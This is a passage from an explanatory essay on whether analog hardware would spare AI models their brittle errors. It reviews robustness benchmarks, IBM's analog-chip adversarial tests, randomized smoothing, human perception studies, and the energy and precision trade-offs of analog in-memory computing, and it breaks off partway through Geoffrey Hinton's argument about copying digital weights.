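Ordinary distortions can also cause surprising errors. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Making the pictures much darker lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 1.6 percentage points, but a slight blur, like a view through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1. Some kinds of resizing and warping lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. The weak points differed between families of models and did not depend simply on model size. All these models ran on digital hardware, so the hardware cannot explain the differences between them.

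Models also make mistakes when a picture contradicts what they have learned. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) tested 16 models on counting features such as a rabbit's ears. The models were right 91.6 per cent of the time on normal pictures but only 49.5 per cent on pictures with an unusual number, such as a rabbit with four ears. People scored 98.9 per cent on the normal pictures and 97.5 per cent on the unusual ones. Most of the models' wrong answers were the usual number. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models counted the legs of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals correctly only 2.12 per cent of the time.

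Gavrikov and colleagues also examined the numbers inside the models and found some of the information needed for a correct count, but the models made too little use of it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the detail was lost when the picture became 0s and 1s.

Rewording a question can have a similar effect. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, rephrased problems without changing the correct answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4 per cent of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 38.2 per cent were solved every time, however they were worded. For example, it correctly added up the thickness of four books, but responded that information was missing when the same problem was split into several questions.

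The 38.2 per cent sounds worse than it is, because failing any single wording counts against the model. The study averaged about 20 rewordings per problem. A model with an independent 5 per cent chance of failing each of 20 rewordings would get them all right only 36 per cent of the time. Thakur and colleagues also tested fairly small models and used another language model, not people, to check that the rewordings kept the same answer.

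Rewording affects some models less than others. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models' average accuracy fell from 61.5 to 54.5 per cent when questions referred to their subject indirectly, but GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall. *PersistBench* (2026) tested how often models misuse what they remember about a user. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrongly brought information about one subject into answers about another in 36 per cent of cases before rewording and 34 per cent after. With only 50 cases, that difference is too small to be meaningful, although individual answers can change even when the totals are similar.

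An AI system's ability can also be uneven across tasks, which researchers call jagged intelligence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the best model in a test of reading clocks with hands was right only about half the time. People were right 90.1 per cent of the time, according to the United Nations University. Models from late 2026 may read clocks better.

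AI programs of the 1980s were brittle for a different reason. They failed when a case fell outside their hand-written rules. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat joked that a medical program would diagnose a rusty car with measles. The program had no rule that cars don't get measles. Today's models avoid that mistake while running on the same basic kind of hardware.

### The same network on an analog chip

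The closest experiment to the fair test comes from IBM. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) used a chip that stores each weight as the electrical conductance of tiny memory cells and multiplies by passing currents through them. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) had already studied the question in simulations in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, but IBM's researchers were the first to use a real chip.

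The researchers used a small network that sorts pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into ten categories, such as ships and frogs. They retrained it with random noise in its weights to prepare it for the imprecise chip, then attacked several versions of it with three kinds of altered pictures. They counted only pictures that a version had classified correctly before the alteration, so that its ordinary mistakes wouldn't count against it.

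| Version of the network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit digital | 88.42% | Lowest |
| Retrained with noise, 32-bit digital | 87.80% | Higher |
| Retrained, digital with 4-bit weights | 86.56% | Higher still |
| Retrained, on the analog chip | 84.31% | Highest |

The analog chip was the most resistant to all three kinds of attack. Lammie and colleagues plot the gain against attack strength rather than giving a single figure. However, the chip's accuracy on unaltered pictures was about four percentage points lower than the original network's.

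The first comparison somewhat favoured the chip, because the researchers designed the attacks on each digital version using that version, but designed the attacks on the chip using a software model of it. So they repeated two of the attacks with full access to the chip. These worked better than those designed on the software model, but still less well than attacks on the digital version with 4-bit weights.

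A language network with about 125 million weights was too large for the chip, so Lammie and colleagues simulated it. The network had to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The simulated analog version again resisted attacks better, but its accuracy on unaltered sentences was lower, at 82.0 per cent instead of 86.2.

The chip's extra resistance to attacks, which fits the critics' prediction, came from noise. A digital simulation of the chip, with random errors drawn from a bell curve, resisted attacks about as well as the chip did. Lammie and colleagues then simulated one source of noise at a time, adjusted so that each lowered the network's accuracy by five percentage points. Noise added to the results of the multiplications protected the network better than noise in the weights, and better than the real chip did. It made no difference whether the errors stayed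 the same or changed with every calculation.

A digital machine can reproduce the benefit, so the experiment fails the second half of the test. Two other points count against the critics. The 32-bit version was easier to fool than the one with 4-bit weights, but finer steps should help if separate states caused the weakness. Lammie and colleagues also expect the protection to shrink as engineers reduce the noise in these chips. If continuous signals were the remedy, a more precise analog chip should be more robust. They suggest adding noise deliberately to other kinds of chip.

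Part of the benefit comes from training, since the retrained network resisted attacks better than the original even on ordinary digital hardware. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2024) also reports that training a network to handle the flaws of analog parts makes it more robust to attacks.

The IBM study tested analog hardware only on deliberately altered inputs, not on reworded problems or four-eared rabbits. There is no obvious reason why analog hardware would help with those. If a network has learned to answer "two" whenever it recognizes a rabbit, it will still do so after its weights are copied onto another chip.

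### Adding noise to a digital machine

Engineers already use noise on digital machines in a method called randomized smoothing. The computer makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and gives the most common answer. In symbols, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) defines it, the answer for a picture x is the category c that maximizes

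P[f(x + δ) = c]

where f is the original network and δ is random noise with standard deviation σ. An attacker's small change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes stay the same.

The method can even guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. *Position* (2025), which warns that such guarantees do not yet make a system secure, gives this size as

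r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of votes for the most common answer and p₂ the share for the runner-up, both estimated cautiously. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose the colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the network labels 90 per cent of the copies "frog" and 10 per cent "ship". Then r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker could change every one of them by nearly 3 steps out of 255 and the most common answer would still be "frog".

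As on the analog chip, the network needs training with noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for an earlier method on pictures in ten categories. With one type of noise, the method guaranteed correct answers despite small changes for 69.8 per cent of the pictures if the network had trained with noise. Without that training, it did so for only 10.2 per cent, about the same as guessing.

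Randomized smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per picture, according to *LipNeXt* (2026), and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* avoids the need for noise by building networks whose output provably cannot change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. These networks run on digital hardware, which shows that computing with 0s and 1s does not force a network to react abruptly.

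### Do people make such mistakes?

If analog hardware prevented strange mistakes, people would not make them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people compared two slightly altered versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. The changes to one version made neural networks lean towards "cat", and the changes to the other made them lean towards a different category. People could look for as long as they liked before choosing the version that looked more like a cat.

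With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the predicted picture 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The effect is small, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance because nearly 400 people took part. A neural network that had not been used to design the changes chose the predicted picture 85.3 per cent of the time.

Larger changes to a picture can fool people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, designed such changes using a neural network trained to resist them. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest changes tested, about 90 per cent of their answers no longer matched the original animal. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network hardly affected their answers.

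These changes were visible. Spread evenly over the picture, they would shift each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. To be misled as often as the attack-resistant network, people needed changes about twice as large.

Individual nerve cells may be easier to mislead than whole brains. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from cells in a region of the monkey brain that helps to recognize objects. Small changes to a picture affected these cells about a tenth as much as they affected the units of an ordinary network, but slightly more than they affected the units of networks trained to resist such changes. The monkeys might still have recognized the objects, since perception depends on many cells together.

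Other evidence suggests that people and networks see altered pictures quite differently. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often tell which label a machine would give such a picture, but *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and fell almost to chance once the experiments ruled out educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features.

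People also make mistakes similar to the other failures. In many visual illusions, two equal lines look unequal even after the viewer has measured them. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", even though they know that it was Noah. Like the models that gave a rabbit two ears, they recognize a familiar subject and give the answer that usually goes with it.

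Rewording a question can change people's answers too. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Of those told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. Of those told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 per cent chose it.

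Analog hardware therefore does not prevent any of these types of mistake. But a change of 2 steps out of 255 strongly affects most networks while barely affecting people, and that difference needs an explanation.

### What explains the difference?

Training is the best-supported explanation, because researchers can change the training while keeping the hardware the same. In adversarial training, developers alter pictures and teach the network to still give the original label. The networks that Reznik and colleagues tested are resistant because they were trained this way.

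However, adversarial training does not make a network categorise pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures that two attack-resistant networks put in different categories, such as "lion" and "race car", and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. Each network agreed with people about half the time, which was nearly inevitable because each person's answer could match only one of the two networks. A fairer comparison uses 17 other attack-resistant networks that were not used to generate the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

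Training data also matter. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that networks learn from still photographs, while people move around in a three-dimensional world and use several senses. They cite studies in which larger training sets made networks more resistant to attack. Familiar data can also mislead a model, as in the rabbit example. Some researchers suspect that models fail on reworded questions because they have memorized the original ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) argues that memorization cannot be the whole explanation, because rewording also turns wrong answers into right ones.

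The training goal may also leave gaps in what a network learns. Most image networks learn only to name objects, while people also use vision to walk, grasp and judge distances. Veerabadran and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on several tasks at once are harder to fool. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studied a small artificial task in which a network had to work out certain sums before making a prediction. The network learned the sums unevenly, which explained part of the unevenness in its predictions.

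The way a network's units are connected probably contributes to its strange mistakes. In most networks that process images, signals travel only forwards, while the visual cortex has many connections that lead back to earlier stages. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which adding such connections made networks more robust. The limits that Boche and colleagues proved for Turing machines are a less likely cause, since they wrote that these limits may be unrelated to the instability of today's networks.

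People also keep learning. Someone who has overlooked a dog's fifth leg will probably look more carefully next time. Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it, so the model can repeat the same mistake with millions of users until the developers train a new version. This difference explains why strange mistakes persist better than it explains why they occur. Chips can calculate new weights after a model's release just as they did before it, so the hardware doesn't impose this limit.

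## What does analog hardware gain, and what does it cost?

The noise in IBM's analog chip made it less prone to errors on altered pictures, but a digital machine can imitate that noise. Engineers build such chips mainly to save energy. If the saving is large enough, digital hardware could limit AI in practice by making it too expensive to run, even if digital hardware can do everything in principle.

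### Multiplying and adding with currents

Analog in-memory computing, the method IBM's chip uses, does most of a neural network's multiplications and additions inside the memory that holds the weights, a grid of tiny cells called an array. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, describe the usual steps:

1. Before use, a machine sets each cell's conductance, which is how easily current flows through it, to represent one weight.
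2. A digital-to-analog converter turns each input number into a voltage and applies it to one row of cells.
3. The current through each cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so it represents the product of input and weight.
4. The cells in a column share a wire, and their currents add up on it.
5. An analog-to-digital converter measures the total current and rounds it to a digital number.

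Suppose the inputs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 volts and the cells in one column have conductances of 10, 20 and 30 microsiemens. The currents through the cells are 1, 4 and 9 microamperes, and the wire carries their sum, 14 microamperes. The column has done three multiplications and two additions at once, without moving any of the weights.

Suppose each conductance is off by about 3 per cent, independently of the others. The three currents are then off by about 0.03, 0.12 and 0.27 microamperes. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.30 microamperes, or about 2 per cent of the total. This is less than 3 per cent because the errors partly cancel.

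They do not always cancel so well. A conductance cannot be negative, so many arrays represent a weight by the difference between the conductances of two cells. If the third weight in the example were negative, the result would be 1 + 4 − 9 = −4 microamperes, but the error would still be about 0.30 microamperes, or more than 7 per cent of the result.

Layers of a large network do not fit into one array, so engineers divide them among several, convert each array's totals to digital form separately and add the results. Rounding therefore happens in every array, not just once at the end.

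### Where energy is saved and lost

A digital chip often spends more energy on fetching a number than on multiplying it. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, puts a 16-bit multiplication and addition at about 75 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) on a chip made with 28-nanometre technology. Reading one byte from a small memory beside the circuit takes about 1,000 femtojoules. Digital chips save energy by using each number several times after fetching it. Even so, a good digital design needed 150 to 200 femtojoules for each 8-bit multiplication and addition.

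An analog array multiplies where the weights are stored, so it doesn't have to fetch them. This helps most when a chip answers one request at a time. In a busy data center, a digital chip can fetch a weight once and use it for many users' requests, so avoiding the fetch helps less.

The currents also take energy. Murmann calculates that applying half a volt across a cell with a resistance of 10,000 ohms, for a typical reading time of 10 nanoseconds, uses 250 femtojoules. That is more than the digital design needed. Cells with a higher resistance use less, but are harder to make all alike.

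Converters are usually the larger problem. Murmann estimates the energy of an analog-to-digital converter, in femtojoules, as

100b + 0.001 × 4ᵇ

where b is the number of bits it can reliably distinguish. For an array with 1,152 rows and 4-bit inputs and weights, Murmann's assumptions require b to be about 9, because the totals usually occupy only a small part of the converter's range. One conversion then takes about 1,200 femtojoules. But the converter reads the sum of 1,152 products, so its share is only about 1 femtojoule for each multiplication. With the other circuits, the total comes to 3.8 femtojoules.

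The advantage can disappear under the same formula. With 8-bit inputs and weights, the converter's share rises to about 67 femtojoules. With 4 bits but only nine active rows, as in one early chip, it is about 62 femtojoules, because each conversion covers so few products.

Engineers also have to calibrate the array. If a converter's range is too narrow, it cuts off large totals, and if the range is too wide, its steps are too coarse to measure small ones accurately. A separate range for every column would help, but the extra circuits could take up about as much space as the converter. Many designs therefore use one range for the whole array, which makes errors larger.

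### Why precision is expensive

Some of the noise in an analog signal is unavoidable, because heat makes electrons move at random. If a capacitor (a part that stores charge) holds the signal, the typical size of this thermal noise is

√(kT / C)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and C is the capacitance. A capacitor of one femtofarad at room temperature has about 2 millivolts of noise. One more bit of precision means halving the noise, and because of the square root, that takes four times the capacitance. The energy needed to charge a capacitor to a given voltage is proportional to its capacitance, so each extra bit costs four times the energy.

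Digital multiplication becomes expensive much more slowly. When a circuit multiplies two n-bit numbers, it combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the energy grows roughly with n². Going from eight bits to nine adds about 27 per cent. The table gives the energy of one multiplication relative to its cost at 4 bits on the same kind of hardware:

| Precision | Digital | Analog, where thermal noise sets the limit |
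|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 6 bits | 2.25 | 16 |
| 8 bits | 4 | 256 |
| 10 bits | 6.25 | 4,096 |

At low precision, analog circuits use less energy than digital ones because they are simpler. For example, a single wire can do addition that would take many logic gates in a digital circuit. At high precision, analog circuits use more energy. Murmann finds that it is hard for analog designs to compete above six or seven bits, although the crossover point depends on the assumptions.

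Many neural networks tolerate 4-bit weights, so they can work on the analog side of this crossover. Synapses are also on that side, since each seems to store between one and five bits in its size. The critics are therefore right that analog signals suit this kind of computation, but the reason is that it needs little precision, not that it needs fine gradations.

Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, concluded that the most efficient machine is a mixture of the two. It should divide its information among many wires, each with the most economical amount of noise. Suppose that an analog wire carrying b bits costs 4ᵇ units of energy, plus a fixed 300 units for its circuits, and that a machine has to represent an 8-bit number:

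- One wire with eight bits costs 65,836 units.
- Two wires with four bits each cost 1,112.
- Four wires with two bits each cost 1,264.
- Eight wires with one bit each, the purely digital solution, cost 2,432.

The best choice here is two wires of moderate precision. A different fixed overhead would change the optimum, but a single very precise wire is nearly always worse. Sarpeshkar thought it likely that the brain computes in this hybrid way, and that this helps explain how it runs on about 12 watts.

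### Mead's case for brain-like chips

*Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), by the engineer Carver Mead, made the original case for building chips that work like nervous systems. Mead estimated that a microprocessor of that time used about 10⁻⁷ joules for each operation and a brain about 10⁻¹⁶, a billion times less. Most of this gap came from how digital chips were designed rather than from the transistors themselves. An operation took about a million times as much energy as switching a single transistor. Mead attributed a factor of about 100 to long wires, which took far more energy to charge than the transistors did. He attributed the other 10,000 to the number of transistors that had to switch, because a digital chip first reduces their varied behaviour to 0s and 1s and then rebuilds multiplication out of simple logic.

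Mead's alternative was to let the physics of the parts do the computing. One example was Misha Mahowald's silicon retina, a chip in which each light sensor connects to a grid of resistors. Each point in the grid connects to six neighbours. Current spreads through the grid, so the voltage at each point settles at an average of the surrounding brightness, weighted towards nearby sensors. The chip outputs the difference between each sensor's reading and its local average, which emphasizes edges and keeps the picture usable in both bright and dim light. A digital chip would have to calculate each average from many separate numbers.

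Mead also argued that large adaptive analog systems would keep working when parts failed better than conventional machines would. Analog systems had to adapt anyway, because no two analog transistors are quite alike.

But Mead underestimated digital chips. He expected them to improve by only another factor of about 100, to 10⁻⁹ joules per operation. The digital design that Murmann describes needs about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules for an 8-bit multiplication and addition, which is 5,000 times less. The comparison is loose, because an operation on a general-purpose processor involves more than a multiplication. Much of the improvement came from following half of Mead's advice, which was to put memory and arithmetic close together. He had pointed out that this would work on digital chips too.

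More than 30 years later, Mead's *Neuromorphic Engineering* (2022) estimated how much might still be gained from the other half. Mead imagined a network with 400 layers, 50,000 units in each layer and a trillion weights. If each weight took up a square 30 nanometres wide, the network would fit on a chip 30 by 30 millimetres. Most of the energy would go to the 20 million circuits between the layers rather than the trillion multiplications. Mead concluded that such a chip could use 10,000 times less power than a digital one.

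Nobody has built this chip, and Mead lists serious obstacles. Analog signals collect noise from layer to layer, so the chip would have to restore them every few layers, which would make it partly digital. For decades, manufacturers have optimized their factories for digital transistors. Programming is also slow, because a machine has to read each cell, adjust it and read it again until the weight is right.

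Many brain-inspired chips are not analog. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth compute with digital circuits, and *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) classes them with standard silicon hardware. SpiNNaker, a machine for simulating large networks of neurons, uses digital processors. These systems copy the brain by having each unit send a message only when it has information to pass on. If only one unit in ten is active at a time, the chip can skip most of the work. This saves energy without any continuous signals, so their efficiency is not evidence for analog computing.

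### Weights that drift

An analog memory cell's conductance changes over time, whereas a digital cell that holds a 1 still holds it the next day. IBM uses phase-change memory, in which each cell contains a small volume of material that conducts well when its atoms form a regular crystal and poorly when they are disordered. IBM's *Inference and PCM Statistical Model* describes how the contrast between these two states stores data. A partly crystalline cell has an intermediate conductance and can represent an intermediate weight.

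Such a cell has three kinds of error. Its conductance never exactly matches its programmed target. Its current fluctuates each time the chip reads it. Its conductance also falls over time because the disordered material slowly rearranges itself. A typical cell loses about a tenth of its conductance whenever its age increases tenfold, so it may lose as much between the first and tenth minute as between the first and tenth day.

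Cells drift at different rates, so multiplying all the chip's results by the same correction removes only the average error. IBM's engineers measured an array of a million cells and built a statistical model of these errors, which lets researchers simulate the chips realistically.

Large language models do not tolerate such errors well without preparation. Karfakis and Gupta simulated Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, on another type of memory with 6-bit converters. One day after programming, its average accuracy on a set of tests dropped from 74.4 to 27.0 per cent. The accuracy of a network that sorts pictures fell from 84.5 to 37.4 per cent.

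One remedy is to train the network with noise, as IBM's researchers did with their picture-sorting network. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel, Chalas and colleagues describe how they prepared two language models, Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion weights and a Llama model with about 1 billion:

1. The original model writes a large amount of text by choosing each word at random according to its own probabilities. This replaces the original training data, which outsiders usually cannot get.
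2. A copy of the model learns to predict the same probabilities as the original. At every training step, the software adds random noise to the copy's weights, typically 2 to 3 per cent of the largest weight in each column.
3. The software measures the copy's error with the noisy weights but adjusts the clean ones. It also cuts off very large weights, so that the others can use more of the cells' range.

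The noise makes training favour weights that still give good answers after small changes. Büchel and colleagues trained on up to 20 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the number used in the original training. In simulations with realistic noise, the adapted models were about as accurate as digital models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. Models trained only to tolerate rounding did worse under noise. Rounding always changes a given weight in the same way, so these models had adapted to those particular errors.

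Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by changing how the network uses the array. First, they subtract each input's usual value before the analog calculation and add its effect back digitally, so the array handles only the part that varies. They then mix the signals so that no single one is very large. Suppose four columns should produce 8, 0, 0 and 0. The converter needs a range that reaches 8, even though three of the four readings are zero. An engineer can add and subtract the weights in suitable combinations beforehand so that each column produces a value of size 4 instead. The converter can then use steps half as large, and a digital circuit recovers the original four numbers.

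In the simulations, this raised Phi-4's accuracy from 27.0 to 72.2 per cent, 2.2 points below the digital original. The picture network recovered to 82.9 per cent. The result suggests that much of the damage came from a poor match between the network and the array rather than from unavoidable noise. But digital circuits have to do the extra mixing and unmixing.

### Can analog hardware learn?

Mead suggested in 2022 that continuous signals might help even more in training a network than in running it. Training makes many small changes to the weights, and if the weights are digital, rounding may cancel a change or make a result jump to the next available value. Mead asked why engineers imitate smooth quantities with 0s and 1s when they could use smooth physical ones.

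Analog hardware is usually less precise than digital hardware, because its noise is much larger than the steps between digital values. A 32-bit number has steps of about one part in ten million, while the conductance of an analog cell may be off by several per cent. Murmann notes that training a network tends to need at least eight bits of precision, more than running it afterwards does.

Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, faced the same problem. They left a language model's original weights fixed in the analog arrays and trained a small set of additional weights for a new task. Although the memory is analog, each cell has only a limited number of distinguishable states, so it cannot store a very small change. Their method adds up small changes until the total is large enough to program. It improved training under noisy conditions for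 Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights.

The standard training method also sends error signals backwards through the network, which requires extra circuits and exact knowledge of how each part responds. Ulmann and colleagues describe an alternative called equilibrium propagation. For each example, the circuit first settles freely into a stable state. It then settles again while a weak signal pushes its outputs towards the correct answer. Each weight changes according to how the squared voltage across its own cell differs between the two states. No error signal has to travel through the network, and the same imperfect circuit does both steps, so training can account for its flaws.

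### What real chips have done

The networks tested on real chips are much smaller than the simulated ones. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (Mackin and Rasch) reports the first test on analog hardware of a reasonably large transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The model, ALBERT, performs tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but does not write text. The chip stores its 7.1 million weights in 28.3 million phase-change cells, or about four per weight. On seven sets of tasks, the analog version's average accuracy was 1.8 per cent below that of the digital original.

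This is good evidence that a transformer can work despite real drift and noise, because errors had to pass through 12 layers. But Phi-4 has about 2,000 times as many weights, and its analog version has only been simulated. Even a good simulation may leave out flaws that appear only when thousands of arrays work together.

Some of the most precise analog results come from solving equations. In 2025, researchers at Peking University described chips that use feedback to solve linear equations. The cells' conductances represent the known coefficients, and the circuit's voltages settle at the values of the unknowns. Each cell was precise to only 3 bits, but the system solved equations with 16-by-16 matrices to 24 bits of precision.

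It did this by repeatedly correcting a rough answer. For example, suppose a circuit solves 3x = 1 but divides by 3 inaccurately, by multiplying by 0.3. Its first answer is 0.3. Since 3 × 0.3 is 0.9, this leaves a remainder of 0.1. The circuit multiplies the remainder by 0.3 and adds the resulting 0.03 to its answer, giving 0.33. The next round gives 0.333. Each round adds a correct digit, although the division is always 10 per cent off.

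The method works only if the machine calculates the remainder precisely. To achieve this, the Peking researchers split each number into 3-bit pieces and stored the pieces in different cells, with conductance levels far enough apart to distinguish reliably. Their analog machine gets its high precision by using separate states, as a digital machine does. The researchers estimated that the approach could be 100 times more energy-efficient than digital processors at the same precision, but this was a projection for larger systems. Ulmann and colleagues warn that in some sets of equations, small errors in the conductances cause large errors in the answer.

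Microsoft's analog optical computer, also from 2025, multiplies with light. The brightness of each tiny lamp represents an input, a panel dims each beam according to a weight, and sensors add up the light that reaches them. Analog electronics then feed the result back into the lamps, repeating the loop until the signals stop changing. Keeping the loop analog avoids converting to digital numbers in every round. It also limits the build-up of noise, because each round pulls the signals towards the same stable state.

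The machine handled 256 weights at a time, or 4,096 when the researchers divided a problem into parts. It classified simple pictures of digits and clothes and reconstructed medical images. Microsoft projected that a much larger version would need about 2 femtojoules per operation, less than a hundredth of what a leading GPU needs.

Another approach replaces both the weights and the fixed curve in each unit with devices that have an adjustable response. Escudero, Zolfagharinejad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physical Analogue Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks based on Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units*, using a tiny silicon device whose output current depends on its input in a complicated way. Their measuring equipment held only one device, so they used it as each device in the network in turn. They estimate that a complete system would use about 200 picojoules (200,000 femtojoules)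 per result on a small task, at least 100 times less than a comparable digital network.

The devices account for little of this energy. Each draws about 50 nanowatts, and a calculation takes 0.6 microseconds, so even 1,000 devices would use only 30 picojoules. Most of the rest must go to converters and other supporting circuits.

### How much does a whole system save?

The largest reported energy savings are usually for one part of a machine. Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024), in *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, designed circuits for attention, the step in which a language model compares each new word with earlier ones. The chip has to store new numbers for every word, so phase-change memory is unsuitable because its cells are slow to write and wear out. They store the numbers as charge on small capacitors instead. In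 their silicon version, the charge decays within a few milliseconds, but the circuit regularly overwrites old words with new ones anyway.

Researchers simulated a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 3 bits for each stored number. When they first transferred the weights to a realistic simulation of the analog circuits, the language model's perplexity was 1,757, so it could hardly predict text. Adjusting the scale of the signals in each layer reduced this to 21, and after further training the model performed about as well as the original. They estimated that the circuits could use up to 100,000 times less energy for attention than a GPU.

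The 100,000-fold reduction in energy applies only to attention, not to the whole model. If attention took 30 per cent of a machine's energy, eliminating that use entirely would save only 30 per cent. The same limit applies to chips that speed up the other multiplications but run attention on digital circuits, as most designs for analog language models do.

Most analog chips also use digital circuits to calculate the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input, so they have to convert the signals after every layer. In *Fully analogue in-memory neural computing via quantum tunneling effect*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding this conversion with diodes that would produce the curve directly. The current through these diodes rises, falls and rises again as the voltage increases. So far, the network has only been simulated, on small images.

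Estimates for whole systems are lower, but some are still large. Karfakis and Gupta cite projections that analog machines could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, for models that fit into their memory. Büchel and colleagues cite a projection of up to 1,000 times for a certain type of language model, if manufacturers can stack the memory cells in many layers. Murmann is more cautious about chips made with standard manufacturing, writing that a realistic advantage of 5 to 10 times would be possible "only if all aspects are considered". In one small design that Murmann discusses, efficiency fell by a factor of about 4.5 when the researchers counted the energy for reading data from outside the array.

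These estimates are hard to compare because they are based on different memories, models and digital hardware. No one has yet measured an analog machine running a large language model on a fraction of the energy a GPU uses. The theoretical advantage of analog hardware at low precision is well founded, but it is uncertain how much of it will remain in a complete machine.

For now, the practical designs are hybrids, in which analog arrays do the multiplications that need little precision and digital circuits handle control, exact sums and anything that changes often. Ulmann and colleagues also describe splitting the work into stages, where an analog circuit quickly finds an approximate solution and further rounds make it precise. A hybrid machine can favour efficiency for some tasks and reliability for others, but every transfer between its analog and digital parts requires a converter.

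### Networks built permanently into hardware

Programmable arrays are still small. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest hold about a million weights each, and that a chip with several arrays holds fewer than 100 million. A model with a trillion weights would need more than 10,000 such chips.

Wright and colleagues propose building a model permanently into a device, with weights that can't be changed. Each weight could then take up much less space, because the device wouldn't need the wires and circuits for changing it. Millions of people now use the same few models for many different tasks, so a manufacturer could build devices that each run a single model and replace them about once a year.

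The first steps in this direction are digital. The startup Taalas has presented HC1, a chip with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 built into it. It reportedly generates about 10,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as GPUs running the same model, and uses about a tenth of the power. Another group has proposed encoding a model's weights in the paths of a digital chip's metal wires, and predicts 1,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs.

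These designs weaken the case for analog computing, because a large part of its advantage comes from leaving the weights in place, which digital hardware can also do. Analog hardware's remaining advantage is more efficient multiplication and addition at low precision.

Wright and colleagues want to go further and let a material do nearly the whole calculation, including attention and each unit's nonlinear function. In their main example, a pattern of light enters a block of glass with a fine internal structure. The structure bends and mixes the light, and sensors read the result at the other end. Each weight would occupy a volume about one wavelength across. At a wavelength of one micrometre, a trillion weights would fit into a cubic centimetre. A cubic metre would hold a million trillion, which would take up about 250 square metres of chip in today's densest flash memory.

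This is still a research plan. Engineers would have to train the network on a very accurate model of the glass, manufacture the structure almost perfectly and find materials in which light beams affect one another strongly enough. They also could not correct a mistake in the finished block. Wright and colleagues therefore expect to combine the block with programmable hardware, probably digital. This hardware would adapt the model to different tasks and could compensate for differences between the trained network and the glass.

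## What does exact copying give digital systems?

A factory could make many glass blocks from one design, but no two would bend light in exactly the same way. Digital chips also differ slightly, but signal restoration removes the effect of these differences, so the same file of weights works on millions of chips. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that large digital systems are therefore probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge. He considers this exactness a great advantage, though critics call it a weakness.

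His argument has six steps:

1. Engineers designed digital computers to follow instructions exactly, which takes precisely made chips and a lot of energy.
2. In return, physically different machines can run exactly the same network.
3. Thousands of copies can learn from different data at the same time and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.
4. The knowledge outlives the machine. If a chip breaks, someone can load the weights onto another.
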